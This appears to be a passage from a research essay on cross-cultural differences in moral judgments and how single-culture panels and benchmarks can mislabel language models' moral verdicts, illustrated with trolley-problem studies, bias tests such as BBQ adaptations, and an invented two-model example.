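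The first experiment varied only personal force. In both versions, the death of the man on the footbridge is a means of stopping the trolley, but in one somebody drops him by operating a switch, and in the other somebody pushes him with a pole. The second experiment tested whether force matters more when the death is a means than when it is a side effect, as earlier American research had suggested. Such an effect is an interaction, a difference between two differences. For example, if force lowers the rating by 0.2 points when the death is a side effect and by 1.4 points when it is a means, the interaction is 1.2 points.

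The last column of the table gives the Bayes factor for the interaction, which is how many times better the data fit a model with the interaction than one without it. Bago and colleagues decided in advance to count a Bayes factor above 10 as strong evidence for an effect, one below 0.1 as strong evidence against an effect, and anything in between as inconclusive.

| Cluster | Drop in rating when the killer uses force | Interaction of force with means | Bayes factor for the interaction |
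|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 0.59 | 1.23 | over 100 billion |
| Southern | 1.10 | 1.00 | 9.4 |
| Eastern | 0.85 | −0.11 | 0.6 |

Personal force made the sacrifice less acceptable in all three clusters, and it did so again when the researchers moved the story to a speedboat and people drowning at sea. The effect was, if anything, larger outside the West, though the margins of error overlap. Using the death as a means also lowered the ratings in every cluster. (This is a different sense of intention from the one in the ten-society study, where the contrast was mostly between deliberate acts and accidents.)

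The interaction is harder to judge. In the Southern cluster it was nearly as large as in the West but narrowly missed the threshold, which it would have met under a slightly different assumption about likely effect sizes. The Eastern cluster showed no sign of it, but that result is inconclusive because only 323 people remained in the analysis, far fewer than the 1,800 or more the researchers had wanted.

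The samples shrank because Bago and colleagues excluded 80.6% of participants from the main analysis, mostly for already knowing the trolley problem, failing a check on what they had read or finding the story confusing. Confusion was about twice as common in the Eastern cluster (19.4%) as in the Western one (9.4%). When the researchers put everyone back in, the interaction appeared in the Eastern cluster too for the trolley, but the speedboat results remained inconclusive in both the East and the South. Because the effect appeared with only one of the two vehicles in these clusters, it is not reliable outside the West.

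Bago and colleagues had expected force and means to matter more in collectivist countries, but their planned analysis found no good evidence for this. *Understanding How Moral Judgments Vary Across Cultures* (Couto, Pilati and Kakinohana, 2025) later tested other cultural traits, using two datasets covering 23 countries. Force again made the sacrifice less acceptable overall, but the effect was weaker in countries that score high on mastery (valuing the power to change the world to suit one's goals), dynamic externality (roughly, combining a belief in fate or divine influence with a belief in effort) and tightness (having strict norms and little tolerance for breaking them). These traits are more specific than "Eastern", but with 23 countries and many overlapping traits to choose from, it would be premature to treat them as causes.

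### A village in Nicaragua

All of these participants could read, and nearly all were online. Winking and Koster (2021), in *Small-scale utilitarianism*, took the trolley cases to a village of about 350 Mayangna and Miskito people in a Nicaraguan forest reserve, where most families grow their own food. They added versions with a cattle stampede, in which a man can save five people either by swinging a gate to send the herd towards one person or by pushing someone off a fence into the herd's path.

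Almost all of the 95 villagers said they would make the sacrifice if it took only a switch (93.5%) or a gate (93.9%). Fewer said they would push a man in front of the trolley (78.1%) or a stampeding herd (62.1%). This order matches the rest of the world, although the difference was statistically clear only for the stampede. However, a larger share of villagers accepted pushing the man in front of the trolley than of participants in any of the 42 countries.

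In a second experiment, 120 villagers rated the man's decision from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good), and the difference between pushing and not pushing almost disappeared. The averages were 3.64 and 3.70 for the trolley, and 3.44 and 3.68 for the stampede. The first experiment also may not have measured stable moral views, because among the 47 people who took part in two rounds of it, the share who refused to act rose from 8.5% to 27.7%.

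It made no clear difference to the Nicaraguan villagers whether the man called someone into the path of a truck to save five others or just failed to warn him as he walked into it. Western participants usually judge the act more harshly than the omission. An earlier study in a Maya community in Mexico also found no difference, though people there rated both as bad and the Nicaraguan villagers rated both as good. Two communities are not many, but the distinction between acts and omissions is a better candidate for a feature whose relevance doesn't transfer than anything in the surveys of 42 or 45 countries.

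The villagers' comments suggest that they understood the choice. In nearly three quarters of the comments, villagers weighed the lives lost against the lives saved. Some villagers mentioned consequences that Western participants rarely bring up, such as the children whom five dead men would leave behind or, in one person's comment, the amount of work it takes to bury five people.

### When the same question measures something else

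In trolley cases, the Yali of Papua, Indonesia, chose to sacrifice one person to save others less often than any previously studied population. The researchers think participants were largely worried about revenge, since a victim's relatives commonly try to avenge his death. If so, the result may not show that the Yali put a person's right to life above the greater good. Participants who refused to pull the switch may have expected that pulling it would lead to more deaths.

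Winking and Koster use this case to argue that researchers can't interpret trolley results without knowing how local people see the consequences. The problem is a failure of measurement equivalence, the condition that a question measures the same thing in every group being compared. Even a perfect translation of the trolley story may not prevent it. In Boston, "no" usually means that the man shouldn't kill one person even for a net gain of four lives. Among the Yali, it may mean that killing one person wouldn't save lives on balance.

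Researchers have several ways to look for such failures, and each catches a different kind. Bago and colleagues used a five-step procedure to check the wording. One group translated the text, a second independently translated it back, and the two discussed any discrepancies. Two fluent speakers from outside academia then said how they understood the result, and the local laboratory suggested changes for its own participants. This procedure is good at finding wrong words, but it is less likely to reveal that a scenario will make everyone in a village think of a feud.

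Researchers can use practice questions to check whether people understand the answer scale. Winking and Koster first had villagers rate someone who brings food to a sick person and someone who steals money from a house. They also trained their assistant to answer questions with neutral phrases such as "one would die", because "killed" might have suggested an answer. Researchers can use a local version of the story, like the stampede, to test whether the results depend on an unfamiliar machine. But they will probably discover something like the Yali's fear of revenge only if they ask people for their reasons or know the community well.

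Questionnaires with many items can also be checked statistically in three stages. Researchers test whether the items fall into the same groups in each country, then whether each item tracks the underlying attitude equally closely, and finally whether people with the same attitude give the same answer on average. A questionnaire about utilitarian attitudes seems to have had a problem of this kind in Turkey, where people who scored higher on the part measuring impartial concern for everyone's welfare also scored higher on psychopathy. *The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale*, which presents a French version, cites this among significant differences between Turkish participants and those in France and the United States. The Turkish items may have measured something other than impartial kindness, or the attitude may go with different traits in Turkey. Comparing only the countries' average scores would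 not have revealed the problem. A single trolley question can't be checked this way because it has no other items to compare with.

### Why direction transfers more often than strength

Differences in how people use rating scales help explain which findings replicate in other countries. A person's rating can be modelled as *a* + *s* × *j*, where *j* is how acceptable they really think the act is, *a* is their general tendency towards one end of the scale, and *s* is how widely they spread their answers. If people in two countries held exactly the same views, with a true acceptability of 7 for using a switch and 5 for pushing someone in a trolley problem, their ratings could still differ because of *a* or *s*.

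| Country | *a* | *s* | Rating for the switch | Rating for pushing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1 |

Only the direction of the gap between the two ratings can be trusted, because the lean *a* cancels out when one rating is subtracted from the other, and the spread *s* can shrink the gap but can't reverse it. Comparing the countries' ratings for the switch would wrongly suggest that people in the second country are less willing to sacrifice anyone, and comparing the sizes of the gaps would wrongly suggest that they care half as much about pushing.

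When an effect has the same direction in two countries but differs in strength, some of the difference may come from how people use the rating scale. Scale use can't explain all of it, because the 42-country study asked people for a choice rather than a rating, and countries still differed in how many people would push. In that study and in Bago and colleagues' three clusters, people agreed that pushing is worse but disagreed about how much worse.

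Effects found in Western samples can also disappear or reverse elsewhere. The difference in how people judge acts and omissions disappeared in Nicaragua, and villagers on Yasawa rated accidents as worse than failed attempts, the reverse of the North American order. Both results come from small communities, which surveys of internet users in dozens of countries don't reach.

Even when the direction of an effect holds across countries, differences in its level can change the majority view. Acceptance of the sacrifice in Switch averages 81%, so most people in a country would refuse it only if acceptance there were more than 30 points below average. In Footbridge, where the average is 51%, most people would refuse in a country just two points below it.

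## How a panel from one culture can mislabel a model's verdicts

People in Los Angeles largely excuse harm done by accident, while people on Yasawa excuse it little or not at all, so panels from the two places might disagree about whether a model should judge kicking someone differently from stumbling into them. People who test language models rarely run into such disagreements, because they either decide for themselves which details are irrelevant or ask only one or two people.

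### Who certifies that a detail is irrelevant

Kilov and colleagues built their benchmark, MORPH-1K, from 1,000 short moral stories that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote. They add three kinds of distraction: an emotional anecdote before the story, irrelevant details within it, or an unrelated chat before the question. For the version with added details, GPT-5.4 first inserted trivia. A program accepted the result only if it had a lower proportion of moral language than the original, as measured by a dictionary that scores words for moral content. GPT-5.4 then added facts that could matter morally in other circumstances but supposedly not in these. Two experts checked 30 altered cases.

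A dictionary can be used to find moral vocabulary, but it can't be used to determine whether a plain fact, such as that two people are cousins, changes what they owe each other. The experts had to judge that, and they reviewed only 30 cases. If one altered story in 20 contained a relevant change, a random sample of 30 would miss every such story about a fifth of the time. A larger sample would solve that problem, but it wouldn't correct a cultural assumption the experts share. Two experts who both thought being cousins was morally irrelevant would approve that change in every story they read. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that their stories are only in English and that their taxonomy of moral concerns is Western.

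In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) compiled and screened the anecdotes themselves. The anecdotes describe things like a pleasant picnic or a foul smell. The researchers left out deaths in the family and other extreme events, which might excuse someone from ordinary duties, and put the word "Later" between the anecdote and the dilemma to separate them. They warn that moral irrelevance is "highly subjective and contextual" and that they can't establish it for every purpose.

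Their results include failures that few people anywhere would defend. In clear-cut cases, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant anecdotes lowered one small model's average probability of choosing the right action by about 30 percentage points.

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Tom van Nuenen and Pratik Sachdeva used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write nearly 30,000 altered versions of the posts. Two reviewers audited 100 of these and both judged that all 100 preserved the core conflict, while 94% passed every check.

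The study classes deleting a sentence as one kind of surface noise. In one post about body image, the deleted sentence gave the narrator's age, sex, height and weight, and at least three of the four models changed their verdicts. Many readers would want to know the narrator's weight. Readers who think young people should accept comments from their elders would also want to know that she was 21. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that even rewrites meant to preserve content can alter something morally relevant, such as the social distance between people, and that the posts reflect particular cultural and socioeconomic perspectives.

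Madur (2026) used no outside panel in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*. Madur wrote 100 scenarios and compared five models' answers with and without "thinking", a setting that makes a model work through a problem before it answers. Ten of the base stories come in three demographic variants, which differ in features such as nationality, race, religion, occupation or criminal history. A model's score is the share of these ten stories in which its verdict differs between variants. Thinking lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's score from 0.30 to 0.10, or from three stories to one.

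Madur calls this inconsistency rather than bias, and points out that the score doesn't show who gets the harsher verdict. But Madur also recommends thinking as a sensible default where fairness matters, which assumes that a lower score is fairer. That assumption is easy to accept for race but less obvious for criminal history, since many legal systems treat a previous conviction as a reason for a harsher sentence.

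In *Discerning What Matters*, one independent expert in moral philosophy chose 12 cases from 30 that GPT-4o had modified. In the first experiment, members of the public compared answers from models and lay people, and 69% of these raters lived in the United States or Canada. The second experiment added answers from professional philosophers, and 73% of its raters lived in the United Kingdom. The raters did not clearly prefer the philosophers' answers to those of lay people, even on which features of a case matter. A panel of philosophers might therefore seem no better than any other at recognising what is relevant, at least to the British public.

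Weather and décor are safer features to vary in an invariance test than rank or kinship. When weather does matter, it is usually through effects that people anywhere can see, such as a child getting cold, so almost any panel would notice the mistake of treating it as irrelevant. Rank and kinship often matter because of principles about what people owe to an elder or a brother, and a panel that doesn't hold those principles is unlikely to notice the same mistake.

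Other researchers vary relationships because they expect them to matter. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) changes how close the people in a dilemma are, citing theories that people feel stronger obligations to those close to them and tolerate more rule-breaking on their behalf. According to *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), models' answers broadly match earlier research on people, who are less willing to report wrongdoing by someone close to them. In studies like these, a verdict that changes when a stranger is replaced by a brother counts as a finding about the model rather than an error.

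### Two models and one panel

An invented example shows how much the panel's ruling can matter. A tester writes 200 pairs of stories. In each pair, someone deals with a person their own age in one version and with an elder in the other. A panel from culture A certifies that age should not change the verdict in any pair. People in culture B agree about 160 pairs, such as those about returning a lost wallet. The other 40 are about contradicting someone in public, which people in B consider acceptable between equals but wrong towards an elder. The tester gives all 200 pairs to two models.

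| Pairs | Number | Model X flips | Model Y flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age is contested | 40 | 36 (90%) | 10 (25%) |
| Age is uncontested | 160 | 8 (5%) | 8 (5%) |
| All | 200 | 44 (22%) | 18 (9%) |

By the panel's count, X is more than twice as inconsistent as Y. But the two models do equally well on the pairs that both cultures regard as a fair test, so the whole difference comes from the 40 contested pairs. On those pairs, all of X's flips are harsher verdicts for contradicting the elder, as B's view predicts. Of Y's ten flips, six are in that direction and four are in the other.

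The best evidence that X is applying a rule is the direction of its flips, which the flip rate leaves out. If each of X's 36 flips had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all of them matching B's view would be about 1 in 69 billion. Random flips could easily split six to four.

A panel from B would keep the invariance test for the 160 uncontested pairs and use a directional test for the other 40, requiring a harsher verdict for the elder version. X would fail on four of the contested pairs and eight of the rest, or 6% of the total. Y would fail on 34 and eight, or 21%. The ranking reverses, although neither model has changed a single answer. (This assumes that B's members think age decisive in all 40 pairs, and not just relevant.)

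A's result also depends on what share of the tester's pairs are contested. If that share is *c* and the flip rates stay the same, X scores 0.90*c* + 0.05(1 − *c*) and Y scores 0.25*c* + 0.05(1 − *c*), so the gap is 0.65*c*. That is 13 percentage points in the example, where *c* is 0.2. It would be about 3 points if one pair in 20 were contested, and 32.5 if half were. A tester with a special interest in manners towards elders could make X look very bad by writing many contested pairs.

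The 5% on uncontested pairs may be noise. When the four models in Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study judged an unaltered post more than once, their verdicts differed about 8% of the time, and surface edits flipped verdicts at about the same rate (7.5%). Y's 25% on the contested pairs is too high to be noise, so something about those stories affects Y. They may simply be close calls. In the same study, verdicts that blamed nobody were several times as likely to flip as verdicts that blamed the other person in the story.

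Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also checked which way verdicts moved, and the results fit the contrast between X and Y. Surface edits moved verdicts about equally in both directions, as noise would. Adding a sentence such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva don't assume this shift is a fault, since a model might reasonably treat other people's opinions as evidence.

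The difference between the panels matters even more if a developer trains a model to lower its flip rate. The easiest way to lower X's flip rate would be to remove its deference to elders, which accounts for 36 of its 44 flips. If training changed nothing else, X's flip rate would fall from 22% to 4% by A's count, but its error rate would rise from 6% to 24% by B's.

Lowering a flip rate doesn't necessarily improve judgment, even when everyone agrees that the varied feature is irrelevant. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, rewarded a small Google model for moral arguments that the model itself rated highly. After training, reversing the order of two options changed its verdict in 6.6% of difficult cases, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy in identifying the morals of classical fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it sided with whichever party was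 telling the story about as often as before. Without training, putting four well-chosen examples in the prompt cut the order effect to 2.1%, but made the model much more likely to accept the assumptions in a user's question.

### When a flip is an inconsistency

Suppose X judges that it is acceptable for Lena to contradict a colleague of her own age at a meeting, but wrong for her to contradict an elderly one. These verdicts are consistent because they concern different acts. They become inconsistent only if we add the claim that the difference in age doesn't matter, which A's panel makes and X does not.

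*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* allows for this by defining coherence relative to a target, which is the set of values, principles or instructions that someone wants the system to follow. A coherent system gives the same verdict as long as every feature relevant to the target stays the same, and it responds to changes that are decisive under the target. X is badly incoherent if the target is to ignore age, but it comes close to meeting the target if the target is to avoid contradicting elders in public, where a model that ignored age would fail.

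The experiments in that paper mostly avoid contested features. To measure stability, the researchers reworded whole scenarios but kept every number and relevant fact the same. The rate at which a model chose an action still shifted by up to 99 percentage points. It is hard to think of a moral principle in any culture that would justify so large a shift from wording alone.

Almost any set of verdicts fits some rule if the rule can be complicated enough, so finding a rule that fits X's verdicts isn't enough to show that X follows it. Y's ten flips, for example, might fit an elaborate rule about which elders have forfeited respect. The evidence that X follows a rule is stronger because people in B already held that rule before anyone tested X, and because the rule predicts X's verdicts on new stories. If X gave the predicted verdicts on 40 new stories about public contradiction, the match would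 be very unlikely to be a coincidence. X might still have no good reason for its rule. It could have learned from its training data that stories mentioning an elder usually end with a rebuke for the younger person.

B's view also supports only flips that treat contradicting an elder as wrong and contradicting an equal as acceptable. Neither culture would defend Y's four verdicts in the opposite direction, or the eight flips that each model makes on stories such as those about lost wallets, so a developer can't excuse every flip by pointing out that cultures differ. The popularity of B's view doesn't make X's verdicts defensible either, because defending them would take a moral argument.

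If X's answers also included the claim that age makes no difference to whom people may contradict, X would be inconsistent on anyone's view. The critic would then need no panel, because the third claim would come from X itself. But asking a model for its principles once is not a reliable way to find out what they are. When Madur asked the five models to name the ethical theory behind each verdict, the theories they named were less stable than the verdicts. Turning on thinking changed the theory in 9% to 19% of scenarios, depending on the model, but changed the verdict in only 1% to 9%.

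The people who deploy a model can also supply the principle. If an insurer instructs a model to ignore claimants' ages, a flip caused by age breaks the insurer's rule, whatever people in A or B think about elders. But the instruction has to name the feature. Shaw and colleagues told models to ignore morally irrelevant context, which did not reliably help and made two of the models more sensitive to the anecdotes. Most people would understand that such an instruction covers picnics and bad smells, but it does not settle whether age is irrelevant. A model that treated age as relevant could follow the instruction and still flip.

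### When the panel shares a prejudice

A prejudiced model could produce the same numbers as model X. Suppose the 40 contested pairs describe a landlord who turns away a prospective tenant, who is a married woman in one version and a divorced woman in the other. A model that approves of turning away only the divorced woman could produce the same 36 flips, all in one direction. Consistency counted in X's favour when the pairs were about elders, but here it would mean that the model discriminates in more cases.

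If a panel's members think that divorced women make unsuitable tenants, they will rule that marital status is relevant and discard the 40 pairs, which are the only ones that could expose the prejudice. The model then flips on 8 of the remaining 160 and scores 5%, which looks like noise. If people in B have a defensible view of elders, A's panel made the opposite mistake in the first example when it kept pairs that it should have treated as contested, and so counted a rule as an error. Discarding every pair that anyone objects to would prevent that mistake, but would more often remove pairs that could expose a prejudice.

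Nobody seems to have measured how often a panel from one culture mislabels a model's moral verdicts, but tests of social bias provide related evidence. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which American researchers designed for the United States, uses short stories about two people. Some questions ask which of them did something when the story doesn't say, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model that keeps naming the person from the stereotyped group is relying on the stereotype.

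A stereotype from one country can mislead people in another. Jin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *KoBBQ*, adapted the bias test BBQ for South Korea and found that drug use, which the American version associates with poor people, is stereotypically associated with rich people in Korea. If a model had absorbed the Korean stereotype and named the rich person, the American scoring would count the answer as going against the stereotype. To avoid this, Jin and colleagues asked 100 South Koreans about each stereotype and dropped it if more than half said they knew of no such stereotype.

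Gomes, Rahman and colleagues (2026) did the same kind of work for Bangladesh in *BanglaBBQ*. They sorted 343 American templates, the patterns from which the test's questions are made. Only 76 could be used after simple translation, another 64 needed changes, and they removed the other 203 (59%). They had good reason to drop many of these, because they depended on American racial categories or concerned groups that are rare in Bangladesh, such as Mormons.

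Gomes and colleagues also removed all the templates about sexual orientation. They say these were framed around American identities and would need separate validation led by the community concerned, which they leave to future work. This decision is reasonable and no sign that they accept the prejudice, but it still leaves a gap in the test. Until someone does that work, a model could be strongly prejudiced against gay people and still do well on the Bangladeshi test.

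Gomes and colleagues wrote 466 templates about stereotypes in Bangladesh, including stereotypes about divorced women in housing and hiring. Three Bangladeshi students judged each template in English, and different students judged it in Bangla. Gomes and colleagues kept a template if at least two of the three students judging in English identified the intended group and the three rated the attitude as common enough on average. They kept 372 templates, but would have kept 396 if they had applied the same standard to the Bangla judgments. Two panels of students from one country can therefore disagree about which items belong in a test, though language may have contributed to the difference.

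All four models that Gomes and colleagues tested showed more bias on the templates that the raters had approved than on those they had rejected. One would expect this if the raters were good at recognising real stereotypes, and it shows how much a model's measured bias can depend on who selects the items.

Gomes and colleagues asked raters to judge the stories as most people in Bangladesh would, and to rate how common the attitude was. A rater who shares the prejudice against divorced women can still answer correctly, because the questions are about what most people think. Panelists validating moral cases have to give their own view of what matters, so the same prejudice would directly affect their answer on whether divorce is relevant to a landlord's decision.

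### Asking several cultures about the same items

No published study appears to have given the same paired moral cases to panels in several cultures and asked each panel whether the varied feature matters. The closest is probably *NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which compared the labels of existing datasets with the opinions of volunteers around the world. One of the datasets, Social Chemistry, contains judgments of how socially acceptable everyday actions are. The researchers took 300 of its items, such as "Telling a woman what to do", and collected 11,294 new ratings from 612 people.

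They then calculated how closely each group's average ratings correlated with the original labels.

| Where participants had lived longest | Ratings | Correlation with the original labels |
|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 8,289 | 0.76 |
| Confucian countries | 528 | 0.75 |
| Protestant Europe | 706 | 0.65 |
| African and Islamic countries | 316 | 0.54 |
| Latin America | 281 | 0.45 |

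In these figures, the original labels seem to represent English speakers much better than Latin Americans, partly and perhaps mostly because English speakers supplied more ratings. English-speaking countries supplied about 28 ratings per item, enough for individual quirks to average out. Latin America supplied less than one rating per item on average, and since participants gave about 18 ratings each, those ratings probably came from only about 15 people.

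Those people also agreed with each other only modestly, at 0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. With so few ratings and so little agreement, even a group whose typical views matched the original labels perfectly could reach a correlation of only about 0.6, which is not very far above the observed 0.45. The result for Confucian countries also doesn't fit a simple contrast between the West and everywhere else, since it nearly equals the English-speaking result with a small fraction of the ratings.

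People within a group also disagree. On average, women rated telling a woman what to do as bad, while men rated it as acceptable. An all-male panel could make the same kinds of mistakes as a panel from a single country.

A larger study of this kind would still not show which pairs are contested, because participants judge single items. Suppose people in one country rate contradicting someone in public at 4 out of 5 for acceptability, whether that person is an equal or an elder, and people in another country rate both at 2. The two countries disagree about each story, but panels from both could certify that age makes no difference. If people in a third country rate contradicting an equal at 4 and an elder at 2, they agree with the first country about the equal and with the second about the elder, yet their panel would reject the pair. Researchers can find this disagreement only by asking about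 the difference between the two versions.

The share of contested pairs in current tests is therefore unknown, and the 40 out of 200 in the example could be far too high or too low for a real test. The share is probably close to zero for anecdotes about picnics, but it could be much higher for Madur's ten stories, which vary features as different as race, occupation and criminal history.

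## When a model's verdict changes with language or country

In the example of Lena, the two stories differed in the age of the colleague she contradicted. A tester can also keep the story the same and change the language of the question, or add a sentence saying which country the user comes from. If a model's answer in English is that Lena did nothing wrong, but its answer in Korean is that she should have kept quiet, the difference may reflect what people in Korea expect of her, or the model may just be worse at Korean.

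In *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024) put Moral Machine dilemmas to several models in ten languages. If a model's preferences differ between languages, they call it inconsistent and count this against it. They also expected a model's preferences in each language to resemble those of that language's speakers. Speakers of different languages don't have identical preferences, so no model could fully meet both standards.

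The language of a question is rarely morally relevant, because translating a story doesn't change what anyone in it did. But it is a clue to where the story takes place, and local expectations may well be relevant. The clue is often poor, since people ask questions in Spanish from Madrid, Lima and Los Angeles. Naming the country where the story takes place gives the model that information directly, which naming the user's country does not.

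### A three-part check

A changed verdict is probably adaptation if the shift goes in the direction that people there hold, if it is stable across similar cases, and if the model can state a reason that would justify it. (Whether a model ought to adapt at all is a separate question.)

A yes-or-no verdict that flips at random will match the local view half the time, so a shift toward that view means little unless it is stable. Even a stable shift could come from the translation, since a harsher word for "contradict" could push every Korean verdict the same way. The model's stated reason helps to rule this out, especially if the reason is respect for seniors and the shift disappears when the colleague is Lena's own age. Without a test like this, the stated reason may be a plausible explanation that had no influence on the verdict.

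### Do verdicts move towards local views?

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tested 13 open-weight models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The paper's revised version includes models from 2026. Its most direct test of adaptation used 194 dilemmas per language and treated the majority answer among native speakers as correct. If changing the language made the models adapt, their Hindi verdicts should have matched those of Hindi speakers about as well as their English verdicts matched those of English speakers.

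The models scored 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi on F1, a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrongly choosing an answer and wrongly failing to choose it. If the correct answers to a two-way choice were evenly split, random guessing would score about 0.5, and giving the same answer every time would score 0.33. Greater disagreement among the Hindi speakers could lower a model's score towards 0.5, but it wouldn't easily explain 0.32. The models more likely failed at the task itself, perhaps by favouring one answer or replying in a form that the researchers' software couldn't read.

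Farid and colleagues also translated dilemmas that Chinese annotators had written and judged. Asking in Chinese gave the models no advantage. Russian did best, at 0.51, with English, Chinese and Spanish close behind. The researchers take this as further evidence that the benefit of English doesn't come from where the judgments originated. But 0.51 is near the level of guessing, so we can learn little about any of the languages from these dilemmas.

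In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) ran a far wider test on 19 models that are now old. Their dataset, MultiTP, consists of 460 Moral Machine dilemmas in text form, translated into 107 languages with Google Translate. For each language, they calculated how often a model spared one group over another on each of six factors describing the victims, such as humans over pets or the young over the old.

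Their misalignment score is the Euclidean distance between these six shares and the human ones, the same measure Awad and colleagues used to compare countries. It runs from 0 to √6, or about 2.45. For countries where people speak several languages, the researchers averaged the scores for those languages, weighted by the number of speakers. Only three models, all from Meta's Llama family, scored below 0.6 overall.

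A low misalignment score doesn't show that a model's verdicts go the way local people would choose. Suppose 75% of people in a country favour the same side on each of the six factors. A model that always makes the majority's choice is off by 0.25 on each, so its misalignment is √(6 × 0.25²), or about 0.61. A model that chooses at random is also off by 0.25 on each, so it gets the same score. GPT-4o Mini scored worst largely because it was so decisive, sparing humans over pets every time.

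In Llama 3.1 70B, the model closest to human preferences, verdicts in English were most like those in Finnish and Chinese, and verdicts in Hungarian were most like those in Kazakh and Uyghur. These groups don't look much like the Western, Eastern and Southern clusters in the human data. In most models, misalignment was also unrelated to how many people speak a language. Llama 3.1 70B's misalignment score was 0.37 in Luxembourgish, 0.38 in Chinese and 0.58 in English. That seems to contradict the advantage of English in the later study, but a model that gives less decisive answers in a language it handles poorly could get a lower misalignment score as a result.

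A model's answers can vary between countries more or less than people's do. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, another older model, 13 questions from international surveys about whether acts such as divorce or tax evasion can be justified, using the languages of each country's survey. People almost everywhere reject political violence, but the model's answers about it varied more between countries than people's did, and many landed near the middle of the scale. On abortion, divorce and similar topics, where people disagree widely, its answers varied too little and clustered in the range typical of WEIRD countries.

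Newer models still have trouble when a question names the country. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to predict how people in 90 societies had rated 150 everyday scenarios, such as flirting or reading a newspaper in various places. The predictions varied less than half as much between societies as the real ratings did. For a typical scenario, the correlation between predicted and real ratings across societies was only 0.23 to 0.33, depending on the model.

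The models did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest this may be because people write more about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour. In a smaller test of 16 societies, asking in the local language raised the correlations slightly, by 0.04 to 0.12. But whether asked in English or Arabic, none of the four models reproduced the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where the survey had used the same Arabic text. These were predictions about manners, not moral verdicts, but a model that can't predict how people in a country judge an act is unlikely to adapt its own verdicts to them reliably.

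### Shifts that culture can't explain

Rewording a dilemma within one language also changes verdicts. Jin and colleagues wrote five paraphrases of each prompt and tested two Llama 3 models in 14 languages. The models gave the same verdict on any two paraphrases 81% of the time, and cultural differences can't explain the disagreement in the other 19% or so. In the study by Farid and colleagues, English and Spanish verdicts on the English-origin dilemmas differed 18% of the time. The two rates aren't strictly comparable because the studies used different models and dilemmas. Still, a researcher who found 18% disagreement between languages would have to measure the effect of rewording before attributing any of it to culture.

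Failed answers also create apparent differences between languages. In the study by Vida and colleagues, 38% of sessions in Arabic were unusable, against 1% in English, because models refused to answer or didn't follow the instructions. If refusals are more common for some kinds of dilemma, the remaining answers will misrepresent the model's preferences in that language.

The best way to separate skill from culture is to fix the values that a verdict should rest on. *MET*, a University of Michigan paper by Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), does this with a benchmark called MCLASH, developed alongside the prompting method that gives the paper its name. The benchmark contains 1,852 situations in English, Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Malay and Spanish. These were adapted from English cases rather than written by local people. A language model replaced foreign details with local ones, and native speakers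 checked and corrected the result. In a Korean version, for example, the technology company Naver might replace Amazon.

Each situation comes with descriptions of characters, and the model has to judge it as one of them would. In one situation, a fire chief in Oregon has let his staff take home wood from trees they cut down. One character values ethical conduct in public service but also thinks people should forgive honest mistakes, so when the model is asked whether that character would find punishing the chief acceptable, the correct answer is "ambiguous". The answer depends on the character's stated values, not on what most people in Oregon or Seoul would say.

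In MET, a model chooses the most relevant of 37 considerations, such as rights, duties or care for others, and then reasons from them in the user's language. The researchers also trained models on the models' own successful answers to similar cases. The table shows the results for one small model, Qwen3-4B, after this training, alongside the agreement with native speakers in the study by Farid and colleagues.

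| Language | Agreement with native speakers, 13 models (F1) | Applying a character's values, Qwen3-4B (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Spanish | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Chinese | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 | not tested |
| Arabic | 0.47 | not tested |
| Hindi | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Malay | not tested | 0.65 |
| Korean | not tested | 0.58 |

The two columns use slightly different versions of F1, so only the order of the languages is comparable. The four languages in both columns come in the same order. The task in the second column required no knowledge of local opinion, yet the model still did much worse in Hindi than in English. Lack of skill is therefore a likely explanation for much of the difference between languages in the first column too, though a larger model might have a smaller gap.

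Lee and colleagues think culture explains more of their results than this. Mentioning contractarianism, the theory that morality rests on agreement, improved scores in Korean and Chinese, which they connect to Confucian ideas of mutual obligation. But they offered this explanation after seeing the results, and the correct answers don't depend on Korean or Chinese opinion. When they trained the model in one language and tested it in another, cultural similarity didn't help much. Training in Chinese raised the Korean score by 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, whereas training in Hindi, which has a word order like Korean's, raised it by 2.1.

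### Telling the model who is asking

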